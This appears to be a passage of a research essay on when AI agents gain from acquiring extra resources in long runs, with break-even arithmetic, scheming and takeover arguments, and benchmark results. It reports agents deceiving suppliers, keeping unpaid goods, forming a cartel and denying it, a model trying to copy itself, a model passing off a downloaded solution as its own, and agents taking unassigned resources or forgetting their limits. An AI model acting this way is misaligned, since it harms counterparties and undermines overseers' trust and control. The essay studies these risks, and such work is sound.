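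The difference in scores gives g, the fractional increase in the rate of work. In a run of T hours, an agent breaks even if it spends Tg/(1 + g) hours getting the extra allowance. If doubling the allowance raised the rate of work by 25%, the break-even time would be two hours in a ten-hour run and eight hours in a 40-hour run. Comparing these times with how long each resource actually takes to get would show which ones an agent has reason to acquire at each run length.

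## Developers' statements: how long agents are trained and how long they are run

An agent needs a long enough run to benefit from a resource, and long enough training episodes to learn to seek it through outcome-based training. Developers publish a lot about how long their agents run but almost nothing about how long their training episodes are.

### How long agents run

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a coding model that could work on its own for hours at a time and had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. Long runs produce more text than fits in a model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. As the window fills, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, prunes the record of the run, keeps the most important parts and continues in a fresh window, a process called *compaction*.

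Eight months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". The phrase comes from a passage on why checking actions one by one is no longer enough, so it describes what such models can do, not how long they typically run. The post was mainly about an internal model, designed to run for very long periods, that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem. OpenAI temporarily paused internal use of that model after it took unwanted actions.

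Anthropic's claims are less exact. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said they could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. Amazon, relaying Anthropic's account, described Fable 5 as running for days. Anthropic's product page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises reports that "could take a week of effort", but this does not indicate how long the model takes to write one.

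Ordinary runs are far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. If a resource raises the work rate by 25%, getting it breaks even when the whole turn is five times as long as the time spent getting it. An agent could therefore spend up to nine minutes getting such a resource in a 45-minute turn and still break even, but only nine seconds in the median turn.

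These figures cover only interactive sessions, where a person is present, and predate the models that Anthropic advertises for work lasting days. Anthropic also concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Runs lasting days were therefore possible but rare in early 2026, at least in this product.

### Targets for longer tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, projects that if the trend in task length holds, in 2026 AI systems could become able to do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

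Both companies measure tasks by how long they take a person, and an agent might need much less time. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer asked Claude to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and it did in about two hours what would normally take two to three days. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a prediction of systems that can take on tasks of hours, days or weeks and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, a task that takes a person 40 hours would take between 24 minutes and four hours, apart from time spent waiting for computations or for people. Agents could therefore complete tasks that take a person several weeks without running for that long.

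Open-ended research may still require long runs. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring. The 800 hours do not show how long any one agent ran, but the score has a maximum, and more computing power keeps helping until the score gets close to it.

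### What is public about training episodes

The most direct public estimate comes from Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, speaking for himself, he guessed that developers would not do reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, but maybe over "a week or a month at most". The episode's summary, posted by its host, Robert Wiblin, puts the limit at a week and describes it as current practice.

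Shah did not name a system or say whether he meant a week of clock time or a week of human work. He recorded the interview before Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, so his estimate is at least three months older than the episode.

OpenAI hinted in two posts that it trains on long attempts, but neither post gives a length. It called GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max its first model "natively trained" to operate across several context windows, so at least some of its training attempts were probably longer than one window. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had been worse at remembering instructions during long attempts and that it had trained its long-running model to do better, which probably required long attempts or something that imitates them. The "weeks" in the July post refer to how long models run in use, so they are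 not evidence that OpenAI trains on attempts that long and do not contradict Shah.

If even a small share of training episodes lasted a week, every hypothetical acquisition in the earlier tables could yield a net gain within a single episode, since the slowest breaks even at 44 hours for an agent that makes no mistakes. Training could then reward gathering resources directly. If nearly all episodes last minutes or hours, a model that gathers resources in long runs must have developed that behaviour some other way.

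### Why long episodes are hard to train on

Published studies use short episodes. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave agents that operate websites up to 30 steps for tasks that mostly take about six. When an untrained agent declared a task finished, they prompted it to pause and think again, which raised its success rate from 23% to at least 28%. Spending the same computation on longer thinking at each step gained less than 3%. Unlike longer thinking, acting again gave the agent new information.

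Shen and colleagues found that prompting did not teach their agent when to explore and when to finish, so they trained it with a step limit that rose gradually. They wanted it to learn to complete tasks before it had many spare steps, which can lead an agent to learn to click links without making progress. The trained agents searched again or backtracked on hard tasks and took direct routes on easy ones. Their success rates on two benchmarks rose by 9% and 8%.

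The longer episodes in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) were only 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-14B, wrote Python code to do everyday tasks in simulated applications, and earned a reward only if its work passed every test. The paper gives two reasons for not training on longer episodes: each extra turn adds running time to every attempt in the group, and a longer attempt has more ways to end in a cut-off or a fault instead of a test result.

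Long tasks also tend to have low success rates, and the trainer learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% in a group of eight and 81% in the group of 32 that the paper used. If each attempt has a 1% chance, it takes about 160 attempts to have an 80% chance of at least one success. If each attempt lasted a week, that would be three years of running time in total for one task in one update.

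The update is also erratic when only one attempt succeeds. In a group of 32 attempts, the success gets an advantage of √31, about 5.6, while each failure gets about −0.18. If the successful attempt began by looking for more processors, the update would strongly reinforce that behavior whether or not it had helped. When few attempts at long tasks succeed, training could therefore teach a useless habit of gathering resources as easily as it could miss a useful one.

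Time is the tightest constraint, because adding computers can't shorten it. The run in *Explore More, Drift Less* made 90 updates, each on 2,880 new attempts by the current model. The table shows the least time 90 such updates would take if all attempts in each update ran in parallel. It also shows the longest acquisition that breaks even in one episode at g = 25%.

| Episode length | Longest acquisition that breaks even | Time for 90 updates |
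|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 hours |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | under 4 days |
| 1 day | 4.8 hours | 3 months |
| 1 week | 34 hours | 21 months |
| 1 month | 6 days | 7.5 years |

Developers can save time by making fewer updates or by reusing attempts, but reuse seems to lower performance. In one training run on a small model, splitting each batch into two successive updates, so that the second learned from attempts by a slightly older model, lowered the final score by 17.4 points. Developers could also start agents partway through a long project and train on the last few hours, but then training would never reward early actions, and gathering resources helps most at the start. Month-long episodes thus look impractical as a main method, and week-long ones are plausible only for a few updates at the end of training. One-day episodes are much more practical and already leave room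 for an acquisition that takes several hours.

### What Carlsmith and Shah each expect

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) considers a model whose incentivized episode lasts a month. No update can depend on anything that happens after the month ends, so training never directly rewards caring about later consequences. A model that gives up some of its score within the month for something later will do worse, and training will push against it. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes.

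Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and learns to predict them better, which gives it much of what it would need to pursue a distant goal. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model which cares about the next month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one which cares about the next five minutes, though he is unsure how to justify it. He doubts one possible justification, that "a month" is a less natural stopping point than "five minutes", because neither seems meaningfully simpler to him. His essay offers no experiments on these claims.

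Shah considers whether training would produce an AI that tries to take over the world. He accepts that developers could easily train models to deceive by accident. But he told 80,000 Hours that if training attempts last a week, the default prediction is a model that cheats and seeks reward wherever that would give it a high score after a week. He said an ambition that requires world takeover would need a significantly longer horizon. He considers it plausible that models could generalise from short tasks to long ones, because he knows of no argument that rules it out, but he doesn't expect it.

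This is a reasonable default for takeover, and the arithmetic on updates supports his premise about episode length. But his prediction gives a reason to expect agents to gather resources within a task. An agent that takes another team's processors on Monday to get a higher score on Friday is seeking reward within the week, just as he predicts. Carlsmith makes a similar point about month-long episodes: a model that cares only about its reward within the month would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if doing so raised its reward before the month ended.

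Shah adds that aligned models will also pursue convergent subgoals, so an agent that gathers resources during a long run may have no improper aim.

### How a strategy could carry over to longer runs

A model trained on one-hour tasks may reason that it should gather resources during a month-long project. The user supplies the long-term goal, so the model doesn't need one of its own. It must be able to plan well beyond the task lengths it trained on, and it must not have learned a rule against gathering resources. The strategy need not have occurred in training, so short training episodes do not protect against it.

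Habits can carry over from training without any planning. For example, a model might learn to begin every task by searching for credentials. Training would reinforce this habit only if it helped within the episode, so the search has to be quick. In a 50-turn episode, an acquisition with g = 25% produces a net gain only if it takes fewer than ten turns. The habit would also appear in short runs, so researchers could look for it without running long ones.

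A fixed habit can look like a response to run length. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of taking a credential it wasn't assigned, it will do so in 21% of day-long runs and 82% of week-long ones. Only a higher hourly rate in longer runs would suggest that the agent responds to having more time. Training can also instil the opposite habit of asking for access or approval. Of the reasons Anthropic recorded for Claude Code stopping on its own, 12% were to request missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. An agent that keeps asking during unattended runs would lose time waiting, but it would stay within the rules.

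Memory between episodes could lengthen the period over which a resource is useful. Suppose an agent works on a project in fifty sessions of 45 minutes each. The 30-minute acquisition from the earlier examples breaks even at 2.5 hours, so the agent cannot recover that time within one session. But if the processors remain available and the agent's notes record how to reach them, the agent recovers the 30 minutes many times over across the project's 37.5 hours.

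Training on separate sessions would not teach an agent to help later sessions, even if the sessions shared a disk. Suppose ten attempts at the same task each have a 40% chance of passing, and one leaves a password on the disk that raises the other nine attempts' chance to 80%. The group's average reward rises to 0.76, but the attempt that left the password still has a 40% chance, so on average it scores 0.36 below the group. The update therefore makes leaving the password less likely, while it tends to strengthen looking for files that others have left. The trainer has to score linked sessions together to reward an early one for helping a later one. Training across several context windows can do this if a single reward covers the whole attempt, because an early window then gets credit for a password that becomes useful three windows later.

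Carlsmith describes another route, in which a developer uses short episodes to train for long-term results. Training can't wait a year to measure a company's profit and repeat this many times, so the developer instead rewards an hour's work according to how likely it seems to lead to profit. A grader who asks how well placed the company is after an hour may give credit for processors, accounts and tools that have not yet produced anything. If so, there is no break-even length, as in the earlier calculation where the score counted everything the agent held at the end.

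Carlsmith expects a grader's judgement to be less precise than feedback from the real consequences. The grader might correctly predict that a plan will make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others, so the developer could instil a different long-term goal from the one it wanted. The model might also learn only to impress the grader. But if the grader is good at predicting results and hard to fool, the model will do best by pursuing the long-term result itself. How much this route matters depends on how developers grade long projects, and they have said little about that.

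Finally, the model might learn a rule that depends on the time available, such as "prepare more when more time remains", and apply it beyond the lengths it trained on. To do this, it needs to know its time limit and to have trained on episodes of different lengths in which the best amount of preparation varied. Shen and colleagues' agents similarly learned to adjust their exploration to the difficulty of the task.

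There is little evidence that such rules extend to longer runs. The agent in *Explore More, Drift Less* trained with 50 turns, and its average success rate rose from 79.5% to 83.2% when the researchers allowed it 100 turns and about twice as many tokens. The same model before this training gained more, from 22.8% to 32.4%, so an agent can use extra turns without having learned to in training. The scores also do not show whether the agents spent the extra turns preparing or just finished tasks that the old limit had cut off. Doubling the length is also a small change compared with going from one-hour episodes to week-long runs, which multiplies it by 168.

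An agent's restraint may carry over to longer runs less well than its competence. A rule given at the start of a run, such as a ban on using other teams' servers, works only while the agent remembers it, and OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as attempts got longer. An agent could therefore still be working on its task on the third day of a run after forgetting what it was not allowed to do, even if training had never rewarded it for breaking a rule. Training the model to remember instructions helped it stay aligned through longer attempts, so developers can correct this problem if they test for it. OpenAI now recommends that evaluations match the length of runs in real use.

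## Experiments in simulated businesses and games

Simulated businesses let researchers run an agent through months of trading in a few hours. They are designed to reward early investment, so they can show whether a model can spend money now to earn more later. A model would need the same ability to benefit from gathering resources during a long task.

### A company that runs for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million in cash and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. The run stops early if cash falls below zero. The model writes Python code to set prices, buy advertising, fund product development, pay for customer support and negotiate with large customers. It can take any number of steps before moving on to the next simulated week.

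Most spending takes time to pay off. Customers pay once a month, research projects take days or weeks, and poor service leads to cancellations later. Investments also lose value, because competitors copy part of the company's improvements and customers then expect more. At the start of each simulated week, the software around the model erases the record of its actions and leaves only its instructions and a notes file, so the model has to write any plan longer than a week in the notes.

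Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table gives the best run of each model.

| Agent | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.76 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
| Eight other models | $33,260 to $75,126 | 0 to 2 |
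| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | bankrupt | 3 |

Taking the best of three runs favors models with erratic results. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its average is about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. Claude Fable 5 may also have had help from another model. Chen and colleagues' project page, *CEO-Bench* (2026), noted in June that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes answered requests that Fable 5 refused.

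The program with fixed rules shows that early investment pays off over 500 days. It spent $6,000 a day on developing the product for a single group of customers, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. That comes to about $332,500 in the first 50 days, a third of the starting cash, and the company ended with more than 15 times its starting cash. But the program had advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues chose it as the best of 24 versions they had tried in the same simulated world, and it used the most effective advertising channel from the start, while the agents had to work out from sales records which channel that was.

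The most successful agent, Claude Fable 5, also spent heavily at first. In its best run, it was down to about $626,000 by day 30, and it kept revising its plans until late in the run. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with $70,620. Part of the difference may lie in forecasting, since an agent that can't predict what an investment will return can't judge well whether to make it. Each week the agents had to predict their cash balance four weeks ahead, and in the first month Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the models that always went bankrupt.

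Chen and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than the same models in a minimal harness. They suspect that the two products' instructions suit software engineering better than running a company.

### Cutting the period to 50 days

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. Every model they tested ended with less than its starting $1 million. They conclude that most models are still weak at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal.

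But 50 days may be too short for investment to pay off. Claude Fable 5 had lost $374,000 by day 30 of its best 500-day run, so a strategy that works well over 500 days would probably have looked like a failure on day 50. If no investment can pay for itself in 50 days, the best an agent can do is spend almost nothing and end just below $1 million after fixed costs. An agent that worked this out and an agent that wasted half its money would both finish below the starting balance. Running the fixed-rule program for 50 days would help show whether a profit was possible, but Chen and colleagues tuned and ran it only over 500 days.

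Early spending would show better than the final balance whether an agent responds to the deadline. An agent that does should spend less in the first month of a 50-day run than in the first month of a 500-day run. One that spends the same in both invests out of habit, whether or not the investment has time to pay off.

### When agents stop investing

The best plan in the compounding model switches from reinvesting to working near the end of a run, and Claude Fable 5 planned something like this. On day 469 of its best run, it wrote a script to forecast its cash over the last five weeks. In the script, it planned to cut weekly spending on operations, which covers support and reliability, from $35,000 to $28,000 for two weeks, then to $14,000 and finally to $7,000. Actual spending may have differed. Good support keeps customers until their next monthly payment, so it is worth little once few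 payments remain. Little was at stake by then, because cash was $12.59 million on day 469 and rose by only about $43,000 before the end.

The other two profitable models stopped much earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 switched from growth to collecting income once it had a cash cushion, and it had no customers left midway through the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol gradually lost all its customers by day 420. Unlike capacity in the compounding model, customers in CEO-Bench gradually leave when spending stops, so an agent that stops too early loses income as well. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up 80 days of revenue, unless keeping the customers would have cost more than they paid.

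Even so, the score gives an agent little reason to stop investing at the right time. The fixed-rule program never cut its spending and still beat every model. It spent about $208,500 on development and advertising over the last 30 days, or 1.3% of its final cash. Training on this score would therefore reinforce investing early much more strongly than stopping.

The bankruptcy rule makes a stopping point harder to find. A company with $30,000 left in the final weeks of CEO-Bench is in a position where an agent does best to gamble, according to the model by Jarne Ornia and colleagues. Spending could therefore rise in a poor company and fall in a rich one with the same number of days remaining, so researchers would have to compare agents with similar balances to see the effect of time alone.

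### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simpler business to run, a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock from wholesalers by email and sets the prices. The benchmark was mainly meant to test whether models stay coherent over long runs, but also to measure how well they acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time.

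Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who played once for five hours. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Runs usually went wrong because the agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the expected date, failed to restock the machine, and then pursued an imaginary problem instead of waiting a few hours. One agent declared its business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

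Agents became less active as these runs went on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales after 102 days on average, 82% of the way through its runs, and the leading models all made far fewer tool calls after about day 120. Much of this decline came from agents that had broken down, and some from averaging over fewer runs as shorter ones ended, so it isn't clear evidence of the switch that the compounding model predicts.

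Net worth included unsold stock at its purchase price, so the scoring also gave agents no reason to stop buying, even on the last day. In its highest-scoring run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while it already had stock in storage. Backlund and Petersson call this mismanagement, and it probably was, although it did not lower the score.

Another experiment varied the resources given to GPT-4o mini, a small model, with five runs for each setting. Cutting the starting balance to $100 clearly reduced sales. Raising it to $2,500 increased them only slightly, within the noise, because the agent did not know how to use the extra money. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales, because the agent tended to keep waiting for the next day instead of trading.

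### Current scores

Andon Labs' successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance, so stock left in the storeroom no longer counts. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The table gives average balances over five or six runs, as of late September 2026 unless it gives another date.

| Model | Balance after one year, from $500 |
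|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | just over $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (by July 2026) | about $5,700 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate from Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the top balance, which GPT-6 Astra earned.

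The two benchmarks rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost twice as much as Claude Fable 5 in Vending-Bench 2, but in CEO-Bench it lost 93% of its starting cash in its best run, while Claude Fable 5 multiplied its cash by more than 12. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the benchmarks reward agents. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that has found workable suppliers and products earns fairly steadily by restocking and selling, whereas CEO-Bench requires large investments that pay back much later. A high score in Vending-Bench 2 is therefore better evidence of steady trading than of long-term investment.

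*AutoVend* (2026) extends the task to a network of vending machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking trip costs money. Each trip is a small investment whose return depends on how much the machine can still sell afterwards. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program with fixed rules for managing stock.

### Profits from deception

Agents in Vending-Bench 2 also took things they had no right to. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers after being told to make as much money as they could in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

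Keeping goods without paying for them acquires resources, but it takes almost no time, so it would raise the balance in a one-week run as surely as in a one-year run. The same is true of giving a false price history to get a discount on the next order. These results show that some models will cheat for profit in a simulation, but they do not show that longer runs make cheating more likely.

Price-fixing is more like an investment, because an agent has to win over its competitors before it can benefit from higher prices. In a version of the benchmark where several agents run vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated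 months later. The three models in the September tests did not collude.

Deception may be more profitable in Vending-Bench than in reality. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. They built CEO-Bench mostly from explicit rules to avoid this problem.

### Building factories

The computer game Factorio comes closer to the compounding model, because players use materials to build machines that produce more materials. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) had language models play the game by writing programs. In one setting, the agent has a fixed set of resources and a specified production task, much like a fixed deliverable. In the other, it has the open-ended objective of building the largest factory it can.

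With the open-ended objective, models discovered ways to grow faster, such as drilling with electric power, but they failed to automate complex products such as electronic circuits. They could therefore make some investments that paid off within the run, but their building skills limited their growth. The two settings differ in resources as well as goals, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of an open-ended objective.

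### Changing the objective

In these benchmarks the agent's instructions or score already favour accumulation. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li et al., 2025) instead introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of prompts that give models various goals and test whether they pursue unintended intermediate ones. He, Li and colleagues expected models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, to show more of this behaviour than models trained on human feedback, and compared the two. In some cases, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

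This is closer to unprompted acquisition than making a profit in CEO-Bench is, because nobody asked for the copies. But the prompts vary the situation as well as the goal, so a higher rate under one goal might come from the situation. The tests are also short, and copying takes no time that the model needs for other work. They can show whether a model associates a goal with such steps, but not whether it would give up hours of progress to take them.

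| Setting | Was run length varied alone? | Trained there or only tested? | Did the objective name money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Yes, 500 days against 50 | Only tested | Yes, final cash |
| Vending-Bench | No, but starting balance and daily fee were | Only tested | The score was net worth, including stock |
| Vending-Bench 2 | No, always one year | Only tested | Yes, final bank balance |
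| Factorio Learning Environment | No | Only tested | No, factory production |
| InstrumentalEval | No | Only tested | In some prompts |

### Reading the losses and the profits

A model that loses money in CEO-Bench may still be responding to the incentive to invest. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average, so it used up its $1 million at about $28,000 a day, four times what the fixed-rule program spent on development and advertising. It was willing to spend early but spent badly. More capable models, or the same model with practice, could learn to spend better, because the simulation would still reward doing so.

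Runs like these could also teach a model to invest. If GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs had been a training group, the run that earned $11.31 million would have received a positive advantage, and the two that went bankrupt would have received negative ones. The update would favour early investment only if the successful run had invested more at the start than the other two.

Models sometimes hold back from spending for reasons unrelated to payoff. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model suspected throughout that it was taking a test, recalled details of the benchmark's paper, and wondered whether its trading partners were real. It ordered only in small quantities and so missed the wholesale prices. A low balance like this one could result from caution about a suspected trap as easily as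 from an inability to plan.

Profit is weak evidence that a model would gather resources when nobody had asked it to. In CEO-Bench, the agent's assigned goal is cash and its instructions list the tools for getting it, so buying advertising and capacity is part of the job. An agent porting a codebase has no such instruction. To use another team's processors, it would have to notice that they would save time and disregard that nobody had assigned them to it. CEO-Bench tests something like the ability to notice useful resources, but not whether an agent would use ones it hadn't been assigned.

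The deception of suppliers is relevant to the second step because it shows agents breaking ordinary rules of business to meet a goal. But that goal was money, and an agent that recognises it is in a simulation may treat lying to a supplier as a move in a game. A better test would ask the agent to keep the machine stocked for a year without mentioning profit. Money would then be useful only for buying stock and paying the fee, so an agent that cheated its suppliers to build up far more than it needed would be accumulating money on its own initiative.

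## Experiments on machine learning research tasks with limited compute

Money was both the goal and the means in the simulated businesses, whereas in machine learning research, compute is only a means to a better model or a faster program. Four features of this work suggest that gathering extra compute should become worthwhile sooner here than almost anywhere else. Scores are usually open-ended, since a model's error can nearly always fall further. Many experiments can run in parallel, so extra machines speed up a large share of the job. Agents spend most of a run waiting for computations. Research agents also often work on shared clusters, where one command starts a job on another machine.

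Compute can be scarcer than an agent's attention. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents improved a language model after its initial training. The agents spent only about 9% of their time reasoning or running tools. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, cost $10,800, while running the agents accounted for 9% of the total cost.

### Sixteen GPUs against one

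The most direct test comes from SkyPilot, which develops a tool for launching jobs on clusters and so has an interest in the result. It used Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which a coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the changes that lower the model's error on held-out text. SkyPilot gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent ran about 90 experiments an hour, compared with about ten on one GPU, and cut the error from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte.

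SkyPilot estimates that one GPU would have needed 72 hours, but this figure comes from a simulation. The ninefold difference in time matches the difference in the number of experiments, so the simulation probably assumes that an agent with one GPU would have run the same experiments one after another. A real agent might have learned from each result and skipped some experiments. It might also have done worse, because SkyPilot's agent tried six model widths at once and saw that wider models did better, which an agent testing one width at a time could easily have missed.

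The agent also noticed, without being told, that some of its GPUs were better than others. Thirteen were Nvidia H100s and three were faster H200s. It saw that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on some machines, worked out which chips those had, and began screening ideas on the H100s and confirming the best ones on the H200s. That difference was larger than the agent's gain in any phase of its search after the first 200 experiments. The agent kept to the 16 GPUs SkyPilot had asked it to use, so it made more use of the faster ones without acquiring any others.

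### Estimating the break-even length

Going from one GPU to 16 is four doublings. If each doubling multiplied the rate of experiments by the same factor, that factor was the fourth root of nine, or 1.73, so g, the gain from doubling compute, is 73%. SkyPilot describes each experiment as five minutes of training and about one minute of the agent's own time, so halving the training time cuts the cycle from 6 minutes to 3.5, which puts g at 71%.

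Two other studies allow similar estimates. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system at Meta that gives each of eight GPUs its own worker agent, and reports about eight times as many experiments as with one GPU. *ComputeWise* (2026) tested eight models from leading developers on research tasks and found that their GPUs sat idle 26% of the time. The table puts each estimate into the break-even formula, c(1 + g)/g, for compute that takes 30 minutes to get.

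| Evidence | Assumption needed to get g | Gain from doubling compute | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2: eight times the experiments on eight GPUs | Every doubling helps equally, and each GPU comes with another agent | 100% | 1 hour |
| Athanor: agents active 9% of the time | They spend the rest waiting for GPUs, and doubling halves the wait | 83% | 1 h 6 min |
| SkyPilot: nine times the experiments on 16 GPUs | Every doubling helps equally | 73% | 1 h 11 min |
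| SkyPilot: five minutes of training in every six | Doubling halves the training time and changes nothing else | 71% | 1 h 12 min |
| ComputeWise: GPUs idle 26% of the time | Doubling halves the other 74% of the run | 59% | 1 h 21 min |

All five rows also assume that the agent does nothing else during the 30 minutes it takes to get the compute, and that an extra experiment is worth as much as an earlier one. On those assumptions, the break-even length is about half the 2.5 hours calculated from the invented figure of 25%. If getting the compute takes only five minutes, the break-even length falls to between 10 and 14 minutes.

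Looking for more machines may delay an agent's work by much less than 30 minutes, because the agent can look while it waits for an experiment. An agent that spends 80% or 90% of a run waiting would therefore have reason to look for more compute even in quite short runs.

### Longer runs or more machines

Benchmarks have varied the length of research runs more often than the number of GPUs. RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks under different time budgets, with up to eight hours per attempt. One task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model.

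*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the runs to 12 and 24 hours. Its 25 tasks ask an agent to speed up or improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Eleven concern single operations (such as multiplying matrices on a GPU), five concern components and nine concern whole systems. Most scores, such as operations per second, have no upper limit. The agent develops its solution on one set of machines and submits it to another, which runs hidden tests.

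The main experiment, 150 runs by six models, had a budget of 11,376 GPU-hours. The agents' own machines accounted for 4,320 and the machines for the hidden tests for 6,768. On one task, the agent had a single GPU for 24 hours, while the testing environment, in a separate container, had seven. If the agent could have used those seven as well, and each doubling of GPUs increased its speed by 73%, it would have worked about five times as fast. Spending half an hour to get them would then have let it do more work in any run longer than 37 minutes.

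Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempt six tasks as one full-length run, as two half-length runs and as four quarter-length runs. Each arrangement used the same total GPU-hours, and only the best of the shorter runs counted. Four six-hour runs in parallel amount to having four times the GPUs, and four copies of the agent, for a quarter of the time. The best of the four quarter-length runs scored 102.6% of what the full-length run did on single operations, 96.9% on components and 77.3% on whole systems.

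More machines could therefore replace time completely on small, self-contained problems, but not on large ones, where later work builds on earlier work. The short runs could not share what they learned, so one agent directing four times as many GPUs might do better on whole systems than these figures suggest. Astra did better on all six tasks with one long run than with short runs, while Claude did better with short runs on three of them.

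In 135 of the 150 full-length runs, the best score improved during the second half. The median gain was only 3% among runs that had scored at all by halfway, though 33 runs gained more than 10%. Astra ranked first overall after a quarter of the time, but Claude ranked first after half and finished with the best score on 17 tasks, compared with six for Astra.

The second half gave the agents more time to think as well as more GPU time, so doubling the GPUs alone would probably have added at most about 3% to the score of a typical run of half the length. A gain that small is hard to detect in training. If scores vary by 30% from attempt to attempt, as the earlier calculation assumed for illustration, a 3% difference would take about 800 attempts of each kind to reach twice its standard error, and each attempt here lasts half a day or a day.

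On a task to compress the data that a video model stores while it runs, Claude Opus 5.5 downloaded the weights of the human-designed solution from the internet and submitted them as its own. A reviewing model rejected the submission before the hidden tests. Claude later developed its own method, which compressed the data almost three times as much as the human one. Because copying the human solution takes only minutes, it would have been just as tempting in a one-hour run.

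### Why extra compute often adds little

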